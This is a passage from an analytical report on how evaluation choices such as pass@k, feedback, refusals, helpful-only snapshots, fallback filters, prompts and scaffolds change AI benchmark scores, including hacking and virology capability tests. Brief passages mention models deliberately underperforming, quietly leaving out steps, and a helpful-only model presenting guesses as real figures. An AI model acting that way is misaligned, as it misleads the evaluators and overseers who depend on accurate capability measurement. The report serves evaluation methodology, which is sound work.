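A higher k can raise the score a great deal. Codex solved 28.8% of its test problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with 100. The best settings may also depend on k. For one small model, Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and the best pass@100 at 0.8. A higher temperature makes a model's choice of words more random, and more varied attempts are more likely to include one that works. A developer that tunes its test for a high k may therefore lower the model's pass@1.

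### Why pass@1 can't be converted to pass@12

The model in the 40-task example is very good at some tasks and very bad at others, unlike a model that has a 0.5 chance of solving each task.

| | 20 tasks at 0.9, 10 at 0.2, 10 at 0 | All 40 tasks at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
| pass@4 | 65% | 94% |
| pass@12 | 73% | Nearly 100% |

Both models score 50% on pass@1. With 12 attempts, the even model will solve almost every task. The uneven model is almost certain to solve its 20 easy tasks and has a 93% chance on each of the 10 harder ones, but extra attempts don't help with the last 10, so its score can never exceed 75%.

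A pass@1 of 50% is compatible with a pass@12 anywhere from 50% to nearly 100%. A model at the low end would always solve the same 20 tasks and never solve the other 20, so it would score 50% for any k. Similarly, a pass@12 of 73% is compatible with a pass@1 anywhere from about 10% to 73%.

If one developer reports pass@1 and another reports pass@12, a reader can't convert either score into the other without per-task results. If the second developer published the number of successful attempts on each task, anyone could easily calculate its pass@1.

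Real results vary in how much they resemble either model. On three sample problems shown by Chen and colleagues, Codex's chances of success were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, much as in the uneven model. GPT-6 Astra's rise from 88.0% to 99.2% within four attempts on SRE-Bench is closer to the even model, since Astra solved nearly all the tasks it had failed at first.

### OpenAI's scoring rules for hacking tests

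OpenAI has used several values of k, sometimes in the same system card.

| Test | Card | Trials per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own capture-the-flag challenges | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | 16 | pass@12 |
| CVE-Bench | GPT-5.3-Codex | 3 | pass@1 |
| Cyber Range (attacks on simulated networks) | GPT-5.3-Codex | 16 | Share of scenarios with at least one success |
| ExploitBench | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 5 | Progress from all five trials combined |
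| SRE-Bench | GPT-6 Astra | 4 for pass@4 | pass@1 and pass@4 |

The pass@12 entry is ambiguous. OpenAI says it ran 16 trials for each challenge and recorded pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts" (trials). If it used the unbiased estimator, a challenge with one success gets 75% of the credit. If it picked the best 12 of the 16 trials, the same challenge gets full credit and the score is effectively pass@16. For a challenge that the model solves 5% of the time, the expected score would be 46% under the first reading and 56% under the second.

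On the Cyber Range, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios, or 80%. A scenario counts as passed if the model succeeds in at least one of 16 trials, so a model with a 4% chance of success per trial would pass a scenario about half the time.

ExploitBench's scoring is more generous than taking the best of five trials. It has 16 markers of progress for each flaw, and a model gets credit for every marker it reaches in any trial. If one trial reaches six markers and another reaches four of those plus two new ones, each trial alone would score 37.5%, but together they score 50%. A model earns full credit if it runs attacker code of its choice in any trial. OpenAI reports 100% for Astra, though it suspects the model remembered some old flaws from training.

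Mixing these rules can hide a large difference between models. The testing company Irregular ran Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on its ten long attack scenarios. Astra solved nine of them at least once, and Sol solved six. Their average success rates were 59% and 27%. Astra leads by about 30 points on either measure, but the models would have looked nearly equal if one developer had published Astra's average (59%) and another had published the share of scenarios Sol solved at least once (60%).

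### Several answers in one trial

An agent that submits another answer in the same trial keeps its files, notes and earlier reasoning, unlike an agent that starts again. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much the share of successful trials rose between the agent's first submission and its last. The gains below are in percentage points.

| Test | Average gain | Not told whether answers were right | Told whether answers were right |
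|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 6.4 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| HealthBench, hard questions | 14.2 | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 14.4 | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17.3 | 9.3 | 25.2 |

Feedback made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where the gain was 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. Feedback also helped on SWE-Bench Pro but had no statistically significant benefit on the other three tests. On HealthBench, which gives partial credit, a trial counted as successful if its best answer scored above the median.

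Most of the gain on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro came within three or four submissions, but on Humanity's Last Exam it took 12 or 13. A limit of three submissions would therefore allow most of the gain on some tests but not on others.

The gains without feedback still come partly from the marking rule. A trial got credit if any of its answers was right, even though the agent wasn't told which one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most of the tests, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models reached a correct answer and then changed it.

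An agent with enough attempts can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question, so McFadyen and colleagues removed such questions from Humanity's Last Exam. On a question with four options, a random guesser scores 25% on pass@1 and 97% on pass@12. The Virology Capabilities Test is harder to guess because the model must pick every true statement, but five statements still have only 32 possible combinations. A high k in pass@k, or repeated submissions with feedback, would make scores on these tests almost meaningless.

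Extra trials also use extra tokens unless the tester divides a fixed budget among them. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long trial with ten short trials that had a tenth of the tokens each. The ten short trials raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but added only about 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. Three of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with the ten short trials. The team didn't make this comparison on hacking tests. Agents often need a long run to make progress on those tests too, so a pass@10 from ten short trials may be a poor predictor of a pass@10 from ten long ones.

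### When an agent would know it was right

Feedback is often realistic in a hacking test. A captured flag is itself evidence of success, and an intruder who opens a locked account can see that the attack worked. McFadyen and colleagues consider feedback most realistic when the answer can be checked outside the model, for example by running a program, and less realistic for open-ended expert questions. UK AISI always told agents in its hacking tests whether they had succeeded, so it couldn't measure how much this feedback helped.

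A person who follows bad virology advice may find out only when an experiment fails, and even then may not know which step was wrong. If a tester tells a model that its answer is wrong and lets it try again, the score will therefore overstate how useful the model would be to someone without an answer key.

pass@k also assumes that somebody can recognise a success. Chen and colleagues describe it as the best of k answers, chosen by an "oracle" that already knows the tests. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of problems with one attempt and 77.5% with 100. But when the team had to choose one answer without the tests, and picked the one to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, it solved only 44.5%. Newer methods may choose better. In a small pilot, McFadyen and colleagues found that a language model could often pick out a good answer on some benchmarks,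 recovering much of the credit lost by counting only one.

Some tests give limited feedback. OpenAI's revised MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, lets agents make up to three submissions and see how each scores on the test data. If GPT-5.3-Codex gave up or asked for a hint during Irregular's tests, Irregular restarted it from where it had stopped. The restart gave the agent another chance and a reason to think it hadn't finished, but didn't tell it what was wrong.

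### Which k fits which attacker

The case for a high k is that an attacker may need only one success. Someone looking for a flaw in a widely used browser can run an agent on a private copy as often as they like, without the browser's maker seeing the failures. They can check automatically whether each attack works and use only one that does. For this attacker, pass@1 understates the danger, and even pass@12 may understate it.

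OpenAI makes a similar assumption when it tests whether attackers can persuade its models to give harmful help. In one test, the attacker gets several attempts, and the model passes only if it resists all of them.

Retries can cost money or give an attacker away, and OpenAI cites both reasons for using pass@1 on CVE-Bench. It says a model that succeeds consistently costs less per successful attack and is more likely to avoid detection by systems that look for large numbers of attempts.

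Cost alone often won't stop an attacker. If an agent succeeds 5% of the time, it will need 20 attempts on average. UK AISI's runs with 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so 20 attempts at that price would cost about $200. Longer attacks can cost far more. Astra took 29 hours and used up to 64 helper agents to produce its first working attack on a browser. Few attackers could afford to repeat a run like that many times.

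Detection is a stronger objection when the target is a live network. One Cyber Range scenario temporarily locks out an agent that sets off too many defences at once. But the scoring rule gives the agent 16 trials, and if each starts with a fresh network, nothing detected in one trial affects the next. A real company might have changed its passwords after the first attempt. Pass@1, or pass@k with a very small k, is therefore a better guide for an attack on one closely monitored target.

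An attacker who doesn't care which company they break into can try each target once. If the agent succeeds 5% of the time, it will break into about 50 of 1,000 similar companies. For this attacker, pass@1 predicts the number of victims, while pass@12 mostly shows how many kinds of system the agent could get into at all.

In biology, a low k usually makes more sense. Someone who gets 12 different answers about a failed experiment may have to test them in the lab, which takes time and materials. They could ask the model 12 times and follow the most common answer, but that helps only if the model is right more often than it makes any one mistake. A test of this strategy would have to score the most common answer rather than give credit whenever one of the 12 is right.

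## Prompts, refusals and helpful-only models

A model that refuses to answer a question about viruses usually gets the same mark as one that answers incorrectly. Suppose a model solves 60% of the tasks it tries but refuses a fifth of all tasks, regardless of difficulty. Out of every 100 tasks, it tries 80 and solves 48, so refusals alone lower its score from 60% to 48%.

A tester can instead leave out the refused tasks, which brings the score back to 60%. But this score is correct only if the refusals are unrelated to difficulty. In each case in the table below, the model could solve 60 of 100 tasks if it refused none, but it refuses 20.

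| The 20 tasks it refuses | Refusals count as failures | Refusals left out |
|---|---|---|
| A typical mix | 48% | 60% |
| All too hard for it | 60% | 75% |
| All within its ability | 40% | 50% |

In a hacking test, a model is probably most likely to refuse tasks that ask for a finished attack, and those tasks also tend to be hard. Leaving refused tasks out of the score could make the model look more capable than it is.

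If a tester publishes the number of refusals, readers can work out how much they could change the score. xAI left two refused tasks out of GPT-5.6 Sol's score on an internal test of AI development work, and reports 52.1% for the other 27. Sol would score 48.5% if both refusals counted as failures, and 55.4% if it had solved both tasks. Either way, it would rank below Grok 4.6 (61.1%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (55.8%), but it could rank above or below Claude Opus 5 (52.6%).

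Extra trials make up for refusals only if the model refuses unpredictably. A model that has a 20% chance of refusing in each trial will almost never refuse the same task 12 times in a row, so its refusals hardly affect pass@12. If it instead always refuses the same fifth of the tasks, its pass@12 can't exceed 80%.

### Refusals in the middle of a run

Refusals are easy to spot in a written test, because the reply usually contains little else. But in an agentic test, the model may scan a target, find the flaw and then decline to write the attack, and the score shows only that it didn't retrieve the flag. The model may also carry on with less effort or leave out a step, which can look like a lack of skill even to someone reading the transcript.

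A filter outside the model can also stop a run, and a long run gives it more chances to do so. If a filter has a 1% chance of blocking the agent on each turn, and one block ends the run, the agent has a 90% chance of getting through 10 turns but only a 37% chance of getting through 100. Harder tasks often take more turns, so the filter would lower scores most on the tasks that best separate strong models from weak ones. A larger token budget would help less than usual, because some runs would end before the agent could use it.

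Testers can search transcripts for refusals. *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi's blog post about that model's system card, quotes Anthropic's description of one such search. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade each of 1,000 randomly sampled transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness. The sample mixed runs from two partly trained snapshots, the final model and a helpful-only snapshot. A check like this can estimate how common refusals are overall, but correcting the score on one benchmark would require counting the refusals in that benchmark's own runs.

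### Which version developers test

Developers can avoid many refusals by testing a different version of the model. They have four main options:

- the released model with its usual filters, which is what most customers use
- the released model with the filters off, which may still refuse because of its training
- a helpful-only model, which has different weights
- an earlier snapshot, which may or may not have had refusal training

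A snapshot can be both early and helpful-only. Anthropic and xAI use different versions for different tests, even within one system card.

| Model | Tests | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Hacking | Final model, safeguards off |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Help with known biological weapons | Several scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Automated tests of help with novel biological weapons | Final model |
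| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Running an online influence campaign | Includes a helpful-only version |
| Grok 4.6 | Hacking and biology capabilities | Final model by default, without production safeguards |
| Grok 4.6 | HackerBench, an internal test that includes requests a model should refuse | Released model, standard safeguards on |

Developers may choose a version for reasons specific to one test. Anthropic used the helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1 for some biology scores because refusals were lowering the results. The card is easy to misread here because Anthropic says on page 15 that it ran all the evaluations in that section on the final snapshot, but doesn't explain until two pages later that several scores come from the earlier one.

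xAI's wording leaves the same doubt about Grok 4.6 as about Grok 4.20, because the company again counts refusal training among the safeguards. If xAI tested the final model, as it says it did by default, the model may still have refused some tasks. xAI doesn't report how many tasks Grok 4.6 refused in its hacking and biology capability tests.

HackerBench gives an idea of how much safeguards could affect a comparison. With each developer's standard safeguards on, Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of harmful or dual-use requests, Claude Opus 4.8 with 22.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 35.7%. These figures suggest that running every model with its safeguards on would be a poor way to compare hacking skill. They can't be used to correct scores on other hacking tests, because those tests use different requests.

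Before comparing any of these scores with one from OpenAI or Google, a reader needs to find out which version the company used for that test.

### Scores marked "with fallback"

Sometimes a blocked request goes to another model instead of being refused. Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 but adds filters. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the filters flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building cutting-edge AI and distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Fable 5 can then refuse the request or pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

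A score "with fallback" therefore combines the work of two models:

score = (1 − b) × A + b × B

Here b is the share of tasks that go to the second model, A is the first model's success rate on the tasks it keeps, and B is the second model's success rate on the rest. Suppose a filter sends a fifth of the tasks to the second model, which solves 40% of them, and the first model solves 60% of the tasks it keeps. The combined score is 56%. It would be 48% if the tester counted the filtered tasks as failures, and 60% if the tester left them out.

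xAI labels Fable 5's scores "with fallback" in its charts, even on coding and office tests, where the filters may rarely have any effect. The label doesn't show how often Opus 4.8 took over. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, a newer version of the command-line test, Fable 5 scored 34.1%, Opus 5 43.5% and Opus 4.8 21.1%. Some of the tasks involve security, so the filters could have lowered Fable 5's score. But if Fable 5 were otherwise as good as Opus 5, and Opus 4.8 solved its usual share of the tasks it took over, it would have had to take over about 42% of all tasks to explain the whole gap. The filters may therefore explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

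On hacking tests, the fallback model can replace the first model almost completely. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5.1, the general-release version of Mythos 5.1, fired consistently on every hacking evaluation it tried. Fable 5.1 therefore performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on these tasks, and Anthropic doesn't report separate hacking scores for it.

On CyberGym, Anthropic reports scores of 83.8% for Mythos 5 and 78.1% for Opus 4.8. If Fable 5's filters fired on every task there too, then as a rough estimate Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5, would score 83.8% without the filters, about 78% with fallback to Opus 4.8, and close to zero if blocked tasks counted as failures.

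Outside testers have had to decide how to handle these blocks. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, also from DeepLearning.AI, distinguishes "pure" tests, which try to measure Fable 5 alone, from "practical" tests, which include refusals and fallback. Most testers used Anthropic's API, which refused flagged requests. They could turn on fallback or count the task as a failure.

In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 took over, but the software recorded the switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer. A tester who didn't check the logs could credit Fable 5 with work that Opus 4.8 had done. The switch is particularly easy to miss in a long run, where one model might do the early steps and the other might finish.

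### Comparing a helpful-only model with the released one

The most direct way to measure the effect of refusals is to run a helpful-only version and the released version of a model on the same test. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 describes one such comparison, on a test of running an online influence campaign. The helpful-only version remained well below the capability needed to run a campaign without human help, while the fully trained model refused. The refusal alone would not have shown whether the model was unable to do the task or unwilling.

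Numerical scores for both versions would be more useful, especially if their training were otherwise the same. xAI's two virology scores for Grok 4 in 2025 don't measure the effect of safeguards, because they came from its business and consumer versions, both without safeguards. GPT-5.5's two CyberGym scores may show that effect, but other settings may have changed too.

A helpful-only model can also score lower than the released one. It may come from an earlier stage of training and lack later improvements in reasoning or tool use. Training meant to reduce refusals could also affect how well it plans or checks its work. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5, some snapshots did better on tests related to biological and other weapons, and others did better on hacking or on working independently.

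A model without refusal training can still refuse some requests. In its Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic reports that the helpful-only model occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of dual-use or harmful biology tasks, but it doesn't believe this significantly affects its conclusions. Biologists and chemists who tested the model also found that it made over-optimistic plans and presented guesses as real figures. Anthropic saw some of these faults in other versions of the model, but says they may be more pronounced in the helpful-only one.

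Suppose the released model solves 60% of the tasks it tries but scores 48% overall because it refuses some. If a helpful-only version refuses nothing and solves 55%, its score is closer to the released model's real ability, but still 5 points too low. If it solves only 45%, the released model's score is the better estimate. A developer measuring the most a model can do therefore has reason to test both versions.

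The model version tested may matter when comparing Anthropic's and xAI's virology scores. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 67.4% for Grok 4.6. Anthropic used the earlier helpful-only snapshot for several scores in the group of tests that includes this one. If the 58% is one of them, the final version of Mythos 5.1 might know more virology than its score suggests.

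### How much the prompt matters

A test's prompt includes the instructions, the required answer format and sometimes worked examples. Testers often write their own. Epoch AI compared the prompts that four common testing programs use for GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Some include an instruction to think step by step, and some require the answer on the last line in a fixed format. The programs' default temperatures range from 0 to 1.

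To see how much these differences matter, Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss with several prompts and temperatures. Its average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a gap of about 12 questions that was not statistically significant. Scores varied by a similar amount when Epoch AI repeated the test with no changes. The prompts may have had a small effect, but the experiment doesn't show one.

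Epoch AI says prompts usually have little effect on modern reasoning models in simple tests like this one, but can have a large effect in agentic tests. An agent makes a long series of decisions after reading its instructions, so a sentence about when to stop or how to use a tool can affect the whole run.

Anthropic tested one such instruction on ExploitBench, the hacking test that awards up to 16 markers of progress for each flaw. In half of the 410 runs, Mythos 5.1 worked without interruption for up to 300 turns. In the other half, if the model stopped early without achieving the full attack, the scaffold told it to keep trying. The average was 11.80 markers without these reminders and 12.61 with them, a difference of about 5% of the maximum. Some of the gain could be chance, but it suggests that the model sometimes gave up when it could still make progress. If only one of two developers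 used these reminders, their scores would differ partly for that reason.

Rewriting the software that runs a test can also change the scores. Anthropic recently updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test to support newer models' thinking and effort settings.

| Model | Older version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59% | 55% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 56% | 59% |

Opus 5 is ahead by 3 points on the older version and behind by 4 on the updated one. Anthropic considers the two versions equivalent and doesn't think the score differences are meaningful. If so, readers shouldn't treat a 3- or 4-point gap between two companies' virology scores as meaningful either.

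### An audit of cybersecurity benchmarks

Berriche and colleagues found much larger effects from some testing choices in their September 2026 audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks. The benchmarks contain 48,662 questions on subjects such as security facts, the severity of vulnerabilities and the identity of attackers, and don't require models to attack systems. The team tested ten models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, four general-purpose models with public weights and four that specialise in cybersecurity.

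For each benchmark, the team compared the published description with the software that ran the test. They saved the models' full answers and, where possible, changed one part of the process at a time. If they changed only the marking rule, they could re-mark the saved answers, so any difference in score came from the rule. Changing the prompt required new answers, so some of the difference could come from ordinary variation between runs.

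In a task from AthenaBench, a model reads about an attack and lists the techniques the attackers used. Berriche and colleagues tried this task with a prompt without examples, one with a few examples and one with instructions to reason step by step. The median gap between a model's highest and lowest scores was 7 percentage points, and the largest was 40.

These figures come from one task, so they don't show the usual effect of prompts across all eight benchmarks. The marking program also read only the last line of each answer, so a model could name the right techniques in its reasoning, leave them out of the last line and get no credit. The gaps reflect how well each prompt suited the marking program, as well as how much it improved the model's reasoning.

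### Faults and choices

The audit found shifts of more than 80 points, but several came from plain faults, which make a score useless as a measure of what the model can do. The table gives examples of faults and of choices, which are settings on which competent testers could reasonably disagree.

| What changed | Model | Difference, points | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 5 or 16 tokens per answer | GPT-5.4 | 81 | Fault |
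| Stopping at the first line break, or letting the model finish | Qwen3.6 | 86 | Fault |
| Marking the written answer, or ranking the options by the probability the model gives them | Gemma-4 | 41 | Choice |
| The same | Qwen3.6 | 27 | Choice |
| Three ways of prompting | The most affected model | 40 | Choice, though marking contributed |

The line-break rule stopped Qwen3.6 while it was still reasoning, before it answered. Its low score therefore did not measure its knowledge of security, and neither did GPT-5.4's score under the five-token limit.

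The two ways of marking multiple-choice answers are harder to judge, and Berriche and colleagues don't consider either better in general. Gemma-4 scored 45.7% when the program marked its written answers and 86.6% when the program ranked the options by probability. Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% with the first method and 59.2% with the second. The difference between the methods was usually much smaller, with a median of 2.8 points among the eight affected models.

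Some cases are neither clearly a fault nor clearly a choice. The paper that introduced CyberMetric, one of the eight benchmarks, specifies a temperature of 1.0, but the published software in effect always picks the most likely next word. Either setting would be reasonable, but a reader who relies on the paper would record the wrong one. Scores for Primus-Merged, a small cybersecurity model, differed by 40 points between the two settings, largely because the setting affected whether the model followed the answer format.

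Leaving out answers that the marking program can't read can produce absurd scores. In one task, the program could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers, and both were correct. The model scored 100% under the benchmark's rule, which excludes unreadable answers, but would have scored 0.2% if they had counted as failures. Leaving out refusals carries the same risk, so testers should report how many answers they excluded.

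The size of these faults is a poor guide to how wrong a developer's published score is likely to be. Many of the largest faults affected only one or a few models, and a developer would probably notice if its newest model scored close to zero. Smaller faults, such as the set-up error that OpenAI later corrected in Astra's HealthBench scores, are easier to miss.

Faults can also come from the company that hosts a model. Epoch AI ran several models with public weights through different hosting companies and found that some returned errors, empty answers or answers cut short. One host didn't receive the reasoning-effort setting correctly, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. A tester who saw only the scores might have concluded that more reasoning doesn't help the model.

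## Comparing the effect of settings with the gap between models

A scaffold or budget that adds 8 points to a score hardly matters if two models are 50 points apart, but it can determine which model scores higher if they are 3 points apart. To interpret a difference between two scores, a reader needs to know the likely size of the setting shift (how much one model's score changes when only the settings change), the model gap (how much two models' scores differ under the same settings) and the sampling error. Sampling error is how much a score would vary by chance if the tester reran the test or used another set of similar tasks.

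### Two models under two settings

A tester can measure the score shift caused by settings and the gap between models by running each model under both developers' settings, which gives four scores. In this invented example, the settings differ only in the token budget.

| | Small budget | Large budget | Setting shift, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 56% | 6 |
| Model B | 44% | 62% | 18 |
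| Model gap | A ahead by 6 | B ahead by 6 | |

The larger budget helps both models, but B gains three times as much and overtakes A. Both rankings are correct, because A is the better model for someone limited to the small budget and B is better for someone who can use the large one.

Readers usually see only two of the four scores, one from each developer. If A's developer used the small budget and B's used the large one, the published scores are 50% for A and 62% for B, so B leads by 12 points. If the developers made the opposite choices, the scores are 56% for A and 44% for B, so A leads by 12 points.

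B's 12-point lead can be split in two ways:

62 − 50 = (44 − 50) + (62 − 44) = −6 + 18

62 − 50 = (62 − 56) + (56 − 50) = 6 + 6

The upper line uses the model gap at the small budget, where B is 6 points behind, and B's setting shift. The lower line uses the model gap at the large budget, where B is 6 points ahead, and A's setting shift. Both splits are correct, but they differ because the larger budget helps B more than A. Statisticians call the difference between the two shifts, here 12 points, the interaction. It always equals the change in the model gap from one setting to the other.

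When there is no interaction, both splits give the same answer, as with the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on HAL, a public leaderboard for agents. Each model scored 34 points more in the coding scaffold SWE-agent than in a general-purpose scaffold, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 led by 22 points in both. The scaffold affected scores more than the model did, but it didn't change the order when both models used the same scaffold. A comparison across scaffolds could still have wrongly put GPT-5 ahead, because it scored 46% in SWE-agent while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 34% in the general-purpose scaffold.

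### How much a score varies by chance

If a model solves a share p of n tasks, with one trial per task, the standard error of its score is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. The measured score is within two standard errors of that score about 95% of the time. For a model that scores 50%, the standard error is 7.9 points on Cybench's 40 tasks and 1.3 points on CyberGym's 1,507 tasks.

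A difference between two scores contains the error of both, so its standard error is about 1.4 times that of a single score. The interaction depends on four scores, so its standard error is twice that of a single score. The table assumes that all the scores are near 50%, where the standard error is largest.

| Tasks | One score | Difference between two scores | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.9 | 11.2 | 15.8 |
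| 108 | 4.8 | 6.8 | 9.6 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| 898 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| 1,507 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

On a 40-task test, a setting could therefore appear to help one model 30 points more than another by chance. To detect the 12-point interaction in the invented example, a tester would need about 280 tasks.

These errors are larger than the 4.6 points in the earlier example of a 40-task benchmark. That figure covered only the luck of rerunning the same tasks, whereas the formula also covers the luck of which tasks the benchmark happens to include. In the 40-task example, running each task ten times would reduce the error from reruns to 1.5 points, but would reduce the total error only from 7.9 points to 6.6. Extra trials can't make up for a small number of tasks if the reader wants to know how good a model is at hacking in general.

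When two models take the same tasks, some of this luck cancels out, because an unusually easy set of tasks helps both. Suppose one model solves 22 of 40 tasks and the other solves 18. From the totals alone, the 10-point difference has a standard error of about 11 points. If the per-task results show that only the stronger model solved five of the tasks and only the weaker model solved one, the standard error falls to about 6 points. The lead is still less than two standard errors, so it could be luck, but the per-task results are better evidence for it than the totals alone.

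Developers sometimes use "noise" to mean more than sampling error. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have a few points of noise, depending on the checkpoint, the scaffold and the run. A different checkpoint is a different model, and the scaffold is a test setting. Only the variation between runs is sampling error, so adding trials reduces only that part.

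### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3

One of the clearest public examples of test settings changing a score comes from ARC-AGI-3, which tests reasoning, not dangerous capabilities. An agent plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the agent takes compared with human players, so an agent loses credit if it solves a game but needs many more actions than people do.

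In September 2026, many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a difference of 92.1 points. The Next Web points out that the two scores come from different scaffolds, and admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison without mentioning this. The mistake is easy to make because ARC Prize's *Results*, a list kept by the foundation that runs the test, has 99.95% for GPT-6 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in the same column and doesn't name the scaffold for either.

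ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's score on both scaffolds. On the Standard scaffold, which is the same for every company's models, Astra scored 62.7%. It scored 99.9% on the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. With Sol's 7.8% from the standard scaffold, the difference splits like this:

99.9 − 7.8 = (62.7 − 7.8) + (99.9 − 62.7) = 54.9 + 37.2

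The model gap on the standard scaffold is about 55 points, and the setting shift for Astra is about 37.

The scaffolds differ mainly in what the model can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official scaffold, as it worked when OpenAI examined Sol's results in July, discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not its reasoning, so it had to interpret the game again every turn. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages.

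The Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. A model that has worked out what a switch does can therefore use that result on later moves, even if its notes don't mention it.

ARC Prize also ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. The last column below is the difference between the two scores in each row.

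| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Setting shift, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The 37.2-point shift reflects changes in both scaffold and effort, because Astra's best standard score came at max effort and its best adapter score at high effort. With effort held at max, changing the scaffold shifts the score by 35.9 points.

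The table also shows that one setting can change the effect of another. Going from no reasoning effort to the maximum raised Astra's score by 27.5 points on the standard scaffold but by only 1.9 on the adapter, where the score was already close to 100%. A tester who used only the adapter would conclude that effort hardly matters on this test.

The adapter's advantage did not come from a bigger budget, since its runs cost less than the standard runs at every effort level. At max effort, the adapter run cost $17,332 and the standard run $26,098. Across the games that Astra solved on both scaffolds at the same effort, it used 49% fewer tokens in total with the adapter.

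### What Sol would score with the same help

The split into 55 and 37 points uses the change in Astra's score between settings. The alternative split requires Sol's score on the Provider Adapter, which ARC Prize has not published. OpenAI ran a similar experiment on the public games. Sol scored 13.3% with the official scaffold and 38.3% when OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and summarised long conversations, a shift of 25 points.

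Sol's 7.8% comes from ARC Prize's semi-private games, which seem to be harder for it than the public ones. With OpenAI's context management, Sol would score about 33% on them if it gained 25 points, as it did on the public games, or about 22% if its score rose by the same proportion as it did there. Astra would then lead by between 67 and 77 points, compared with 55 on the standard scaffold. In either case, the difference between the models accounts for more of the 92 points than the difference in settings does.

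Chance is unlikely to change that conclusion. Even if ARC Prize had used only 25 games, the standard-error formula would give a standard error of about 11 points for the 55-point gap. That figure is a rough upper limit, because models can earn partial credit on each ARC-AGI-3 game.

The 25-point shift in Sol's score between settings is less certain because there are only 25 public games. Its standard error could be up to 12 points. The error is probably smaller than that, since Sol played the same games under both settings, but the true shift could plausibly be 10 points larger or smaller than OpenAI's figure.

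### Did the settings put Sol ahead of Claude Opus 5?

OpenAI's experiment was also news because Sol had a closer rival in Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16% for that model, a record when it came out on 24 July. Five days later, OpenAI published Sol's score of 38.3%, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported OpenAI's claim that two settings had put Sol ahead of Opus 5.

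That comparison mixes two sets of games. Opus 5's official score comes from the semi-private games, while Sol's 38.3% comes from the public ones. The estimates above suggest that Sol would score between 22% and 33% on the semi-private games with OpenAI's settings, which ranges from 8 points behind Opus 5 to 3 points ahead.

Opus 5 might also score higher under other settings. ARC Prize had little time before the release, so it tested Opus 5 only at high effort. According to The Next Web, Nvidia later built a scaffold in which Opus 5 cleared every level. That doesn't necessarily mean a score of 100%, since the score also depends on the number of actions, but it suggests that changing the settings can have a very large effect on the score.

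Even the 22-point gap between the official scores may not be entirely due to the models. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had connected to Sol through an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If so, Opus 5 got more help than Sol from the same scaffold. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, said that letting companies use different settings creates "a potential parity issue", which he accepts if the settings and costs are clearly reported.

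The claim that Sol overtook Opus 5 is unproven. Settling which model scores higher would require running both on the same games, each with its own company's context management.

### Eighteen models in several scaffolds

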